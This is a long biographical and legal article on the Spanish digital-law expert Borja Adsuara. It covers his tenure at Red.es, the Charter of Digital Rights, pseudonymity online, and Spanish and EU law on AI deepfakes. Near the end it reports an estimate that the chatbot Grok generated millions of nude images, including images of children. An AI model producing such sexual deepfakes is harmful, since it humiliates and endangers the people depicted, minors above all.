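# Borja Adsuara: career, work on digital rights and commentary on AI law

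## Legal training, Red.es and teaching

Borja Adsuara Varela is a Spanish lawyer who advises, teaches and writes on digital law. He ran Red.es, the state-owned entity that carries out the Spanish government's digital programmes, until August 2013. He later helped draft the Charter of Digital Rights, the government's 2021 document on how existing rights apply in digital settings, and has since commented publicly on AI law.

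Red.es started out in television. A 1988 law created its predecessor to carry broadcasting signals as a monopoly. That service ended in April 2000, and the state then gave the entity a new purpose. The *Resolución de 23 de julio de 2012* (2012), published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, lists its functions. Red.es keeps the register of internet addresses ending in .es and takes part in ICANN, the international body that coordinates such names. It also advises the government, promotes digital technology, and runs an observatory that tracks telecommunications and internet use. A December 2003 law added RedIRIS, the network that links Spain's universities and research centres. Red.es belongs to the ministry in charge of digital policy, which in Adsuara's time was the Ministry of Industry, Energy and Tourism. It has its own assets, buys under private law and hires under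 ordinary labour law, but its budget and accounts follow the state's rules.

Digital law (*derecho digital*) is the Spanish legal profession's name for the rules on data protection, online speech, platforms, electronic identity, online copyright and AI, treated as one field of practice. It has no single code. The reading list in Universidad de Navarra's guide for lawyers, *Posicionamiento y reputación en Derecho Digital*, includes the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, and Spain's own laws on telecommunications, audiovisual media and start-ups. This reading is in addition to a general legal training. Universities teach the field under the same name, and Moisés Barrio, counsel to Spain's Council of State, has been professor of digital law at four universities in Madrid, including the Complutense. The field also draws on older areas of law.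 Adsuara Varela's *Pseudonimato y anonimato en internet*, for example, needs Spain's copyright statute, the EU's data protection regulation and the EU's rules on electronic identity to answer one question about assumed names online.

### Training and appointment

According to the Universidad Complutense de Madrid's staff page, *Fco. de Borja Adsuara Varela*, Adsuara took a doctorate there in 2021, eight years after leaving Red.es, with a thesis on a Jesuit's treatise on justice and law. This is the only degree with a firm source. The first law degree must have come much earlier, but there is no dependable source for its date or university, or for any public posts Adsuara held before Red.es.

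The date Adsuara started at Red.es is also uncertain. The earliest dated evidence of him in the post is a resolution in the gazette publishing the entity's 2011 accounts, which he signed as director general on 23 July 2012. He could have been appointed weeks or many months earlier. There may be no decree appointing him, because Red.es's own board chose the new director general in 2013, 2015 and 2023. The secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence chaired the board when it made the 2023 choice (Red.es, 2023), so the government was involved in that decision.

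The end date is much more certain. Adsuara signed the next year's accounts resolution on 9 July 2013 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2013). On 30 August, the trade news site ESMARTCITY reported that the board had named César Miralles to replace him as director general. The records therefore cover a little over thirteen months of Adsuara's tenure, which was longer by an unknown amount.

ESMARTCITY gave no reason for the change. Miralles had been finance director of Red.es and had previously worked in public finance, including running the treasury of the Canary Islands government. Miralles had also worked on the objectives of the Digital Agenda for Spain, the government's digital strategy, and named carrying it out as the priority on taking over. That suggests continuity of policy, but it doesn't explain why the board wanted a new director. Miralles didn't stay long either, and ESMARTCITY reported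 that in June 2015 the board appointed Daniel Noguera, who had been running the secretary of state's private office, as the replacement. Short terms seem to have been normal in the post, and any explanation of Adsuara's departure would be guesswork.

### The Digital Agenda for Spain

Adsuara's documented months in charge coincide almost exactly with the making of this strategy. The government's presentation, La Moncloa's *Agenda Digital para España*, sets out the steps. The drafters began by assessing the country's position, using data from Red.es's observatory, a March 2012 expert group report and OECD recommendations. They consulted more than 180 companies, associations and public bodies, which submitted over 1,100 proposals. In July 2012 they put a draft online for public comment and received some 500 more. The government approved the final text on 15 February 2013, according to Red.es's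 annual report, *Memoria de actividades 2013*.

The result was broad. As the Ministerio de Hacienda (2014) summarised it, the Agenda had 106 lines of action under six objectives:

- faster networks
- a larger digital economy
- better online public services
- trust in the digital sphere
- research and development
- digital inclusion and the training of new specialists

Nine specific plans were to turn these into projects, but Red.es's annual report lists only eight. The slides in Gobierno de España's *Digital Agenda for Spain* divide the nine into three cross-cutting plans, one for the public, three for companies and two for public administration. Red.es's list matches that division except that it has only one plan for public administration, which covers digital public services. The missing plan is probably the other one in that group.

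The plans came out late in Adsuara's tenure. All nine were due in the first half of 2013, according to the slides, but the ministry had only just published the first seven when ESMARTCITY (2013) reported on them on 9 August, three weeks before the news about Miralles. They covered work already under way as well as new projects.

The same caution applies to the Agenda's budget, which Miralles, when appointed, put at 2,000 million euros. Red.es could not have spent all of that itself, because its entire income in 2013 was 168 million, and three years at that rate would come to about a quarter of the sum. The Agenda grouped the digital policies of the whole government, and Red.es carried out some of them.

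One small contract gives an idea of what that part involved day to day. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de la Entidad Pública Empresarial Red.es* (2013) records that Red.es hired Deloitte Advisory to support its work on the Agenda, specifically on the digital economy and digital content. Red.es advertised the contract on 27 December 2012, seven weeks before the government approved the Agenda, awarded it on 28 February and signed it on 26 March. The price was 346,200 euros before tax, the maximum Red.es had set in the tender.

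### A shrinking budget

Red.es marked its tenth anniversary in 2012 with a long review of its work, *Una década trabajando por una Sociedad en Red*. Adsuara signed the prologue with Víctor Calvo-Sotelo, then secretary of state for telecommunications. It is a conventional anniversary text, full of thanks to partners, with little that could be called a personal programme. According to the body of the review, Red.es had 225 staff in June 2012 and was redesigning its strategy around the coming Agenda. The new aims were to help companies become more productive and sell abroad, to create jobs, and to save public money, partly by providing shared computer services to other administrations.

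Saving was not optional. The review and the 2013 annual report together show how quickly the money was going (in millions of euros; the 2012 column is Red.es's forecast during that year):

| Source of income | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | 194.0 | 109.2 | 109.2 |
| European Regional Development Fund | 54.7 | 36.2 | 24.7 |
| Commissions and agreements with other public bodies | 56.4 | 59.8 | 20.8 |
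| .es domain fees | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Other | 5.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Total | 317.1 | 216.7 | 167.8 |

Income fell by almost half in two years. A cut by the state accounted for most of the first drop. The second came when the recession left regions and local councils with less to put into joint projects. Red.es typically signed an agreement with a ministry, region or council, bought equipment and services from private firms, and then claimed part of the cost back from the European Regional Development Fund, which pays for investment in the EU's regions. With fewer agreements, Red.es had less spending to certify and less European money to claim.

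Red.es blamed the fall in 2013 on the European refunds. But compared with the 2012 forecast, the refunds were less than 12 million euros lower, while commissions and agreements were 39 million lower. Spending on outside services also fell, from 128 million euros in 2011 to 56 million in 2013. Red.es lost 37.5 million euros in 2010 and 21.7 million in 2011, before the documented part of Adsuara's tenure began, and was still making a loss in 2013, of 11.2 million.

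### The projects

Most of the remaining money went on large programmes for public services. The biggest was in health, with a budget of 94.3 million euros for 2009 to 2014, which the health ministry and Red.es shared. It paid for electronic prescriptions and connecting the regions' patient records. By October 2013, sixteen of Spain's seventeen regions had joined the common record system, and 16 million patients had entries in it.

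By the end of 2013, Red.es had equipped 782 court hearing rooms, scanned almost 2.5 million pages of case files and given the regions its software for recording hearings. The schools programme had reached 2,585 schools and installed 4,953 interactive whiteboards. Another programme, worth 33.3 million euros over five years, helped small firms to start selling online. A much smaller one gave the National Library the means to collect and store digital publications.

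Adsuara deserves credit for less of this than a list under the director's name would suggest. The health programme dates from 2009, those for courts and schools from 2010, and the one for small firms from 2011. The National Library project did begin in 2012, with a budget of 1.5 million euros. The annual figures for 2013 combine eight months under one director with four under another, and Miralles wrote the introduction to them. Adsuara can fairly take credit for keeping these programmes going on a falling income while the entity reorganised itself around the Agenda. Accounts and annual reports are not enough to establish which decisions were Adsuara's own and which came from the secretary of state or the board.

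### Since 2013

After Red.es, Adsuara moved to advising and teaching. The biographical note to Adsuara's article on pseudonyms in *Telos*, the Fundación Telefónica's magazine, describes the author as a teacher and adviser with expertise in digital law and digital strategy. This brief self-description includes no firm, clients or dates. The consultancy is therefore the hardest part of the career to assess, because there is good evidence that Adsuara offers such advice but almost none about who has taken it.

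In August 2024 the Universidad Complutense de Madrid listed Adsuara as a *profesor asociado* in its Faculty of Law, in the subject area of philosophy of law. The literal translation, "associate professor", can mislead English-speaking readers because it suggests a senior full-time academic. In Spain a *profesor asociado* has a part-time contract and works mainly outside the university, which fits a practising adviser well. Philosophy of law, which deals with what law is and what makes it just, matches his doctorate, though a former head of Red.es might have been expected to teach digital regulation.

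The *Telos* note also mentions a 2019 prize for good practices from the Spanish Data Protection Agency, which enforces privacy law. It gives only the prize's name and year, so it is unclear which work won.

The last post in the note is a seat on Section One of the Intellectual Property Commission, a body within the Ministry of Culture. Under Spain's Intellectual Property Law, Section Two of the Commission handles websites that infringe copyright, and Section One deals mainly with collecting societies, the organisations that license music, films and books on behalf of many authors at once and collect the fees. Section One mediates and arbitrates in disputes about that system, sets certain fees when a society and the users of its catalogue cannot agree, and checks that the societies' general rates are fair. A broadcaster that thinks a society is charging too much for music, for example, could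 bring the dispute to Adsuara and the section's other members.

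## Free speech, the Charter of Digital Rights and pseudonymity

Adsuara was writing about free speech in the press for several years before joining the group that drafted the Charter of Digital Rights. The reading list at the end of TELOS's *Unos Derechos Digitales para la nueva realidad*, an article from 2020, contains five of these columns:

- "Constitución e Internet" (The Constitution and the internet), *El País*, 9 December 2016
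- "La libertad de expresión existe para poder decir cosas que pueden molestar" (Free speech exists so that people can say things that may upset others), *Bez*, 25 December 2016
- "Fundamentalista de la libertad de expresión" (Free-speech fundamentalist), *Bez*, 26 March 2017
- "Trump, redes sociales y libertad de expresión" (Trump, social media and free speech), *La Información*, 3 June 2020
- "Carta de Derechos Digitales y Libertad de Expresión en las Redes Sociales" (The Charter of Digital Rights and free speech on social media), *La Información*, 17 June 2020

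The list gives titles and dates but not arguments. The two *Bez* headlines sound like a defence of offensive speech, but headlines are weak evidence. Adsuara may either accept or reject the label "fundamentalist".

### The 2020 article

Adsuara probably wrote the article too, though no byline confirms it. Its reading list contains only his columns, and halfway through it digresses to discuss Antonio Pérez, the Jesuit on whom Adsuara was then finishing a doctoral thesis.

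It opens with the question of why Spain needed another charter of digital rights when several already existed, including one from Barcelona in 2019. Its answer is that people already have their fundamental rights, under the UN's Universal Declaration of 1948, the Spanish Constitution of 1978 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000, and what remains is to adapt the exercise of those rights to digital settings. An editorial in TELOS (2025) repeated the point five years later.

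That leaves open how much a charter should include. It could cover only guarantees and remedies for fundamental rights online, or it could add lesser rights derived from them. Spanish laws have created many of these derived rights since the first data protection statute in 1992. The article recommends against a charter that merely collects them, but it recommends making the collection anyway, to find the gaps.

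Some charters are declarations by the people's representatives against those in power, such as Virginia's in 1776 or France's in 1789. Others are granted by a ruler. Spain had two of these, Joseph Bonaparte's Bayonne Statute of 1808 and the Royal Statute of 1834. According to the article, neither was a true constitution, because the ruler was only choosing to limit royal power. Magna Carta falls somewhere in between, because rebel barons forced King John to grant it. A digital charter could likewise be granted by those in power or won from them, and they now include companies as well as governments.

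The article's harshest criticism is of Title X, the part of Spain's 2018 data protection law that lists digital rights. Its nineteen articles range from net neutrality to the right to disconnect from work and the digital will. The government's bill, which was meant to adapt an older law to the EU's data protection regulation, contained none of these provisions. Title X was added by amendment, "through the back door" and without public debate, so the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, never reviewed it, and the experts who appeared before parliament never commented on it. The article also criticizes Title X for using the word "guarantees" in its heading but providing none.

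According to the article, some of the experts the government had convened wanted to take Title X out of the data protection law and pass a separate organic law, the type of statute Spain requires for fundamental rights. Adsuara was one of the convened experts, but the article doesn't say which of them held this view. The writer seems to have sympathised with it, since the article remarks that Title X should never have been in the data protection law.

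Other specialists shared the complaint about haste. Cotino Hueso, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Valencia, argued in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a 2022 book of commentary on the Charter, that a statute achieves little by merely announcing a right to internet access, and that the rules on workplace surveillance caused almost more problems than they solved. Cotino Hueso also cited a more favourable view from the jurist Rallo Lombarte, who saw the 2018 law as a qualitative leap in protecting people from technology.

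The article ends by arguing that a charter written in 2020 should differ from one written in 2000, when there were no smartphones and social networks mattered far less. Big data and AI had since become powerful, so it made sense to extend the list in Title X. The article calls for a charter that would not obstruct these technologies, but also would not simply be imposed by governments or industry.

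### Antonio Pérez and the thesis

Adsuara defended his thesis, *Antonio Pérez S.I. Su tratado sobre la justicia y el derecho*, on 21 January 2021, while work on the Charter continued. The first part reconstructs Pérez's life course by course and corrects earlier biographies. The core of the thesis studies the legal philosophy in Pérez's treatise. Adsuara also added a third part that was not in the original plan (Adsuara Varela, 2021).

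The 2020 article borrows Pérez's idea that the law really protects freedom, even when it seems to protect particular goods such as health, money and honour. Pérez called these material goods, and considered freedom a formal good that a person can apply to any of them at different times. On this view, theft is wrong more because the owner can no longer decide what to do with the money than because the money is gone.

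This idea has an obvious appeal for someone working on digital rights. If the law protects freedom in whatever a person applies it to, a new technology changes what the freedom is applied to but leaves the right unchanged. This provides a philosophical basis for adapting existing rights instead of inventing new ones. It is much less helpful when two people's freedoms conflict. If someone posts an insult, both they and the person insulted have a claim, and a court has to weigh speech against honour, which is one of the goods that Pérez put second.

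### Drafting the Charter

The Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence launched the Charter of Digital Rights project in the summer of 2020. It first asked the public, through representative organisations, about problems, opportunities and aims, according to the Spanish bar's response (Abogacía Española, *Consulta pública para la elaboración de una Carta de Derechos Digitales*, 2020). It then consulted experts internally and held a second public round, which ran until December and drew more than 250 contributions.

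The Charter was more likely adopted in July 2021 than in June, the month Cotino Hueso gives. The final text cites a law of 9 July, and ESMARTCITY (2021) reported on the Charter on 16 July. The final text also calls a decree of September 2020 "recently approved", so the drafters were evidently updating a version from autumn 2020.

Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021) lists Adsuara as one of five *ponentes*, or drafters, with Susana de la Sierra, Ricard Martínez, Manuela Battaglini and Moisés Barrio. Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo coordinated the group, which also included twelve other experts and representatives of two ministries and the data protection agency. The document does not record who wrote which section, and a footnote says that the members did not agree on everything and do not necessarily share all the proposals. Adsuara later wrote the commentary on the pseudonymity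 section, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that he had a large part in drafting it.

The Charter has 28 sections, covering subjects from identity and inheritance to work, health, AI and neurotechnology. The section on AI says people may ask for human intervention and challenge automated decisions that affect them. But the preamble states that the Charter is not legislation and creates no new fundamental rights, so nobody could win a case on the Charter alone. It describes new conflicts, suggests principles and offers public authorities a common frame of reference.

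Cotino Hueso thought a non-binding text was a good idea after the experience with Title X, but was disappointed by the result. The drafters were free of the constraints of legislation and could have written a wish list, like the letter Spanish children send to the Three Kings before Epiphany, but most of what they wrote was already in legislation or case law. Portugal's digital charter, which Cotino Hueso considers shallower, has been a law since May 2021.

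The Charter has still had some influence. In *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a chapter for a judges' training course, Cotino Hueso (2024) identifies Spain's 2022 equality law as the first statute to incorporate the Charter explicitly, including through a duty on public bodies to reduce bias in their algorithms. The chapter also finds the Charter's influence in the EU's 2022 declaration on digital rights and the Ibero-American charter of 2023. According to TELOS, the Charter matters more for the framework it offers than for any immediate legal force.

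By the 2020 article's test, the Charter looks more like rights granted by the government than rights won by the people. A secretariat of state commissioned it, invited experts wrote it, and the government adopted it. The public could comment, but the people's representatives did not proclaim it. It also did not replace Title X, which its preamble lists among the advances it builds on.

### What pseudonymity means

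Under Section IV of the Charter, on pseudonymity, people may enter digital environments under a pseudonym, as far as technology and existing law allow, unless the activity requires personal identification. The system must make it possible to re-identify them after a judicial decision, in the cases and with the safeguards that the law provides.

Adsuara's chapter in the 2022 book, which describes him as a teacher of digital law at Universidad Villanueva, places the right to pseudonymity between identification and anonymity. According to Cotino Hueso's summary, Adsuara treats pseudonymity as an extension of the right to an identity. He says it is not new, because it already existed offline, but considers its recognition online an advance, above all for free expression. The chapter's heading reflects both points by putting the word "new" in brackets.

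Adsuara Varela returned to the subject in November 2025, in an issue of TELOS that was part of the work of the Digital Rights Observatory, a public-private body led by Red.es (TELOS, 2025). He spends much of the article distinguishing similar terms. An anonymous speaker gives no name, and under absolute anonymity, which Adsuara opposes, nobody can trace the speech to a person. A pseudonymous speaker uses a chosen name, and a judge can find out who is behind it. Many Spaniards call this *pseudoanonimato*, but that word would mean false or incomplete anonymity.

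Pseudonymity concerns how a person acts in public, while pseudonymisation concerns how an organisation handles data. A hospital might replace patients' names with "patient 1" and "patient 2" and keep the key elsewhere. Researchers can then use the records without knowing whose they are, and if they find a treatment that suits patient 2, the hospital can still find that person. Anonymised data, such as totals in a statistical table, would not allow this, since no additional information can lead back to an individual. Pseudonymity and pseudonymisation both depend on a link to the person that somebody can restore.

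Adsuara draws on literary history to argue that social media users should have the protection that pseudonyms gave writers. Writers used pseudonyms to escape persecution and censorship, and women published under men's names when society disapproved of women writing. Spanish copyright law has long let authors choose between their own name, a pseudonym or sign, and no name at all.

Adsuara calls pseudonymity a fundamental right. This is hard to reconcile with the Charter, which, according to its preamble, does not create such rights. The claim is easier to defend if pseudonymity is a way of exercising free expression or the right to an identity, as Adsuara describes it elsewhere in the same article. Its strength in court would then depend on those rights and on ordinary legislation.

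Adsuara holds that only a judge, and no administrative authority, may lift a pseudonym. The article states this with little argument. Cotino Hueso explains that requiring a judicial decision protects users against abuse by the authorities and arbitrary limits on speech. For example, a user who criticises a ministry would have little protection if the ministry could look up the user's name.

The EU's 2024 digital identity regulation (2024/1183) makes part of this idea binding law. It sets up European digital identity wallets, which people can use to prove their identity or some fact about themselves. Adsuara quotes several passages on pseudonyms. Wallet holders should be able to use a pseudonym whenever the law does not require their legal identity, and the wallet must be able to generate pseudonyms that the user chooses and manages. Nobody has to use a wallet for private services, but very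 large platforms must accept one if the user wants to use it, ask for no more data than necessary, and respect freely chosen pseudonyms.

The rules therefore add a practical tool to what was only a principle in the Charter. However, the passages Adsuara quotes do not address who may unmask a user, so they do not directly support the rule that only a judge may do so.

### An insult and an age check

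Suppose a user called "Quevedo77" posts a message full of insults that accuses a local shopkeeper of fraud. The shopkeeper knows only the pseudonym. Suing the platform may not help. Under the Charter's section on free expression, which follows existing law, a platform is not normally liable for a message it did not originate, alter or select. It can become liable if it learns that the message is unlawful and fails to act diligently. The author is responsible for the content, so the shopkeeper needs the author's name.

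The shopkeeper has no power to unmask "Quevedo77" and takes the matter to court. If the judge finds that the law permits it in such a case, they order the platform to hand over the data it holds on the account. This might be a name, or only an email address and a record of connections, in which case the judge can turn to the telecommunications operator. Until the court identifies the user, "Quevedo77" has the same protection as every other pseudonymous user. After that, the case can proceed like any other.

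Adsuara's example is a criminal investigation into insults, slander, threats or incitement to hatred. The Charter leaves it to other laws to determine whether a purely civil claim is enough to identify a pseudonymous user. The procedure fails if nobody has kept usable data, or if the platform is abroad and ignores the order. Adsuara does not discuss either problem.

Age checks on adult websites are simpler because they only need to establish that a visitor is an adult, not who the visitor is. Adsuara thinks people should be able to prove their age under a pseudonym, without handing over all their personal data. The Charter needs a solution like this because another section promotes age verification to protect children, and a check that recorded every adult visitor's identity would undermine the right in section IV.

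### Full anonymity and real names

According to Cotino Hueso, some contributors to the consultation on the Charter argued that pseudonymity was not enough and that people needed a right to full anonymity, especially where their safety was at risk. For example, a whistleblower may fear an employer with good lawyers, and a dissident may fear the courts.

Adsuara replies in general terms that absolute anonymity amounts to impunity, which a state under the rule of law cannot tolerate. This seems hasty, since most people who speak anonymously have committed no offence to be punished for. The 2025 article begins by quoting the writer Álex Grijelmo, who accepts that anonymity sometimes deserves protection as if it were a right, but the article does not explain what should happen in those cases. Its historical examples also raise a problem, because a pseudonym that a judge can lift gives little protection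 to a writer hiding from the authorities if the judges serve those authorities. Copyright law, Adsuara's main precedent, also lets authors publish with no name at all, though Adsuara has a partial answer, since the publisher may still know who the author is.

If every system must allow re-identification, somebody also has to store the data linking pseudonyms to real people, including people who have done nothing wrong. A leak or a dishonest employee could expose them without a judge's involvement. Adsuara does not address this danger directly. The wallet rules should reduce it because platforms would collect less data, but they would not remove it, since a judge can lift a pseudonym only if a link to the person still exists somewhere.

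Other contributors to the consultation wanted the opposite, full identification of users, hoping to prevent hate speech and false news. Adsuara has a better case against them. The law can require identification where it is indispensable, such as when someone buys goods or pays a fine, and a judge can already identify a suspected offender. Making everyone else give up their privacy would add little to accountability. It might still deter some abuse, but the article offers no evidence either way.

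Pina makes a more moderate proposal in *Redes sociales*, an August 2024 paper for the libertarian Fundación para el Avance de la Libertad. The paper followed riots in Britain and a call by Spanish prosecutors to restrict anonymity on social media. Pina would have users register with a real identity by default and then allow them a few aliases. People under repressive regimes, protected witnesses and others with a legitimate need would get special protection, and the platform would keep their real identities.

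Pina and Adsuara both accept that users can hide their names from the public and remain traceable, but they differ over who can trace them. Pina would have the platform reveal who is behind an alias in a police investigation or when a user breaks the platform's own rules, and does not mention a judge. Under Adsuara's rule, neither the police nor a moderator could decide that alone, which protects unpopular speakers much better.

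Pina's main target, though, is the bot farm, where one operator runs thousands of automated accounts to simulate a crowd. Pina would limit the number of accounts for each internet connection and physical address. Court orders against individual users would be a slow way to deal with bot farms, which Adsuara doesn't discuss in his article. Compulsory registration might work better, but it would also give platforms the real name of almost every user, and defenders of anonymity worry about platforms storing such data.

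## Commentary on the AI Act and deepfakes

No dated interview, column or broadcast has been found in which Adsuara gives an opinion on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, or on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI. Some may well exist in the archives of *El Mundo*, *ABC*, *El Español*, RTVE, Onda Cero, Cadena SER, *Newtral* and *Confilegal*, which have not been searched.

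The most relevant sources contain little about AI law. The 2020 article, probably Adsuara's, mentions AI in passing, and the Charter has a section on AI that any of its drafters could have written. A 2024 chapter advises lawyers to use AI, but this doesn't reveal a position on regulation, since a lawyer can recommend a tool and still want strict rules for it.

It is hard to call Adsuara a go-to commentator on AI from this record, which has no dated example of a journalist seeking Adsuara's legal opinion. Judging by their titles, Adsuara's five columns in *El País*, *Bez* and *La Información* between 2016 and 2020 are about free speech and the constitution. Adsuara's latest dated piece, a 2025 article in *TELOS*, is about pseudonyms.

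The columns are a poor sample, though, because they are known only from the 2020 article's reading list. That list probably favours digital rights, and it ends more than two years before ChatGPT came out and AI became everyday news, so it can't show how often anyone has consulted Adsuara since.

There is no opinion from Adsuara to check, so there is no disagreement with another jurist to report. The law is easier to establish, and Spain has had a well-known deepfake case since 2023.

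### Labelling under the AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas' practical guide, *Reglamento (UE) de IA* (2024), treats banned practices, high-risk systems and transparency duties separately. Banned practices include scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its suppliers and the employers who use it have many duties. Most other uses carry few obligations or none. The large general-purpose models behind chatbots have their own rules.

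Deepfakes as such fall under the AI Act's transparency duties. The law firm Garrigues takes the definition in Article 3(60) as the starting point even for criminal cases. The definition covers AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and that a viewer would mistake for authentic.

Article 50 requires suppliers of image generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Obvious satire and art need only a discreet notice. Under the 2024 text, both duties and most of the high-risk rules began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and giving suppliers of existing generators more time to add the marks, so the original dates for those two parts may no longer apply.

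The AI Act's disclosure rules would have done little for the victims of sexual deepfakes. They require professional users such as advertisers to label deepfakes, but they don't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate. A fake nude picture of a real girl would also humiliate her even if it had a label.

### The Almendralejo case

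In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, complained that fake nude pictures of their daughters were circulating. According to The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025), the app ClothOff had generated the images of about 20 girls from real photographs of them clothed. By the time the parents found out, local children were sharing the pictures on social media and somebody had posted them on pornographic sites.

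Spain had no specific offence for sexual deepfakes. In a student law thesis, *Tipificación de las deepfakes sexuales en el Código Penal Español* (2024), Araúz Mateu asked whether existing offences could be adapted to cover them, and named Articles 197.7, 173.1 and 208 of the Criminal Code as candidates. Article 189 was also available because the girls were minors.

| Article | What it punishes | Fit with a sexual deepfake |
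|---|---|---|
| 197.7 | Sharing intimate images, obtained with the person's consent in a private place, without permission to share them | Poor, because nobody ever took the intimate picture |
| 173.1 | Degrading treatment that seriously harms a person's moral integrity | Good, if the humiliation is serious enough |
| 208 | Serious insults to a person's dignity | Reasonable, but the penalty is only a fine |
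| 189 | Child pornography, including realistic artificial images | Good, but only if the victim is a minor |

The main dispute is whether a deepfake violates the victim's privacy. One view is that privacy offences protect true information about a person, so an image has to show the person's real features. On this view, a deepfake reveals nothing because the body is invented. The opposing view is that the face is real and that people who believe the picture treat the victim as if someone had exposed her. This describes the harm better, but Article 197.7 is worded for genuine recordings, and a criminal court may not extend an offence by analogy to conduct that the legislature left out.

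Lloria García, a professor of criminal law at the University of Valencia, raises the same difficulty more generally in *Inteligencia artificial, deepfakes y violencia de género*, asking whether existing criminal law can protect people from misuse of AI without breaking its own safeguards.

In Judgment 86/2024, of 20 June 2024, the juvenile court in Badajoz found fifteen minors responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment and twenty of distributing child pornography, apparently one of each for every girl. It did not need to rely on the privacy offence. The child pornography findings were possible because Article 189 covers realistic images of a minor even when they are artificial.

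The judgment is a weaker precedent than it looks. It was a *sentencia de conformidad*, in which the defendants accepted the charges, so the court did not have to decide whether the offences fitted the facts. It also leaves adult women in a worse position, because if the victims had all been adults, Article 189 would not have applied and the prosecution would have had to rely mainly on degrading treatment.

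The Spanish Data Protection Agency took up the case separately. A recognisable picture of someone is personal data even if part of it is false, so anyone who spreads it needs a lawful basis under data protection law. The agency fined one minor €2,000, reduced to €1,200 for prompt payment. The Irish Times called it the first case of its kind in Spain. The fine is small for images of about 20 girls, but using data protection law avoids having to decide which crime the pictures amount to.

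If, as Adsuara holds, only a judge may lift a pseudonym, the agency could not by itself identify a user who posted such pictures under an assumed name. It would have to wait for a court before it could fine anyone, while the pictures continued to spread. There is no record of Adsuara drawing this conclusion.

### The two Spanish bills

To fill the gap in criminal law, the government proposed a new Article 173 bis in a bill to protect minors online. The justice minister, Félix Bolaños, presented the plan in March 2025. The Star reported in *Spain seeks to criminalise AI-generated sexual images* (2025) that deepfakes "of a sexual or seriously insulting nature" would become crimes against moral integrity. This would place the new offence next to degrading treatment and avoid the privacy dispute, since a prosecutor would not have to argue that a false picture revealed something true. Despite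 the bill's name, the article would also protect adults, who have the most to gain from it.

The proposed offence covers people who spread, show or pass on the material without the victim's permission, but not someone who makes a fake and keeps it to themselves. There is a case for that limit, because the humiliation comes mostly from other people seeing the picture, and a ban on private creation would be hard to enforce without searching people's devices. However, a victim can't know that a stored picture will stay private, and if someone shares it, the law can only punish them after the harm is done.

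The problem has grown since Almendralejo. In a February report on social media offences, La Moncloa (2026) cited an estimate that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had generated more than 3 million nude pictures in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That would be over 270,000 a day. Prosecuting individual users could deal with only a tiny fraction of them, which is a good reason to regulate the companies that supply the tools as well.

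Spain's separate AI bill is closer to that approach. The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but each country must pass legislation to name its supervisors and set most of the penalties. The government sent the bill to Congress on 26 May 2026. *New law in Spain targets AI fake sexual images after growing fears* (Grace, 2026) described the bill mainly as a ban on sexual images made with AI without the person's consent, a subject that had particularly worried parents.

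The conservative leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo then won the general election of 29 November 2026 (Adán Rodríguez, 2026, *Quién es Borja Sanjuán, el concejal valenciano al que las redes han*). Under the standing orders of Congress, pending bills lapse when the chamber dissolves, and a new government that wants them has to start again. Spanish electoral law sets the vote 54 days after the decree that calls it, so Congress must have dissolved around 6 October.

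The AI bill therefore had a little over four months to pass, including July and August, which fall outside parliament's ordinary sessions. It very probably lapsed, though no record of its final status was found. It is less clear whether the deepfake offence passed. The government approved that bill in March 2025, so parliament had about eighteen months, enough time to pass it. However, an undated Garrigues article described the criminal reforms as pending, and there is no firm evidence that parliament completed them before the dissolution.

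If both bills have lapsed, prosecutors can still charge people with the offences used in the Almendralejo case, and the Data Protection Agency can still fine those who spread deepfakes like the ones in that case. The AI Act also still binds companies in Spain.
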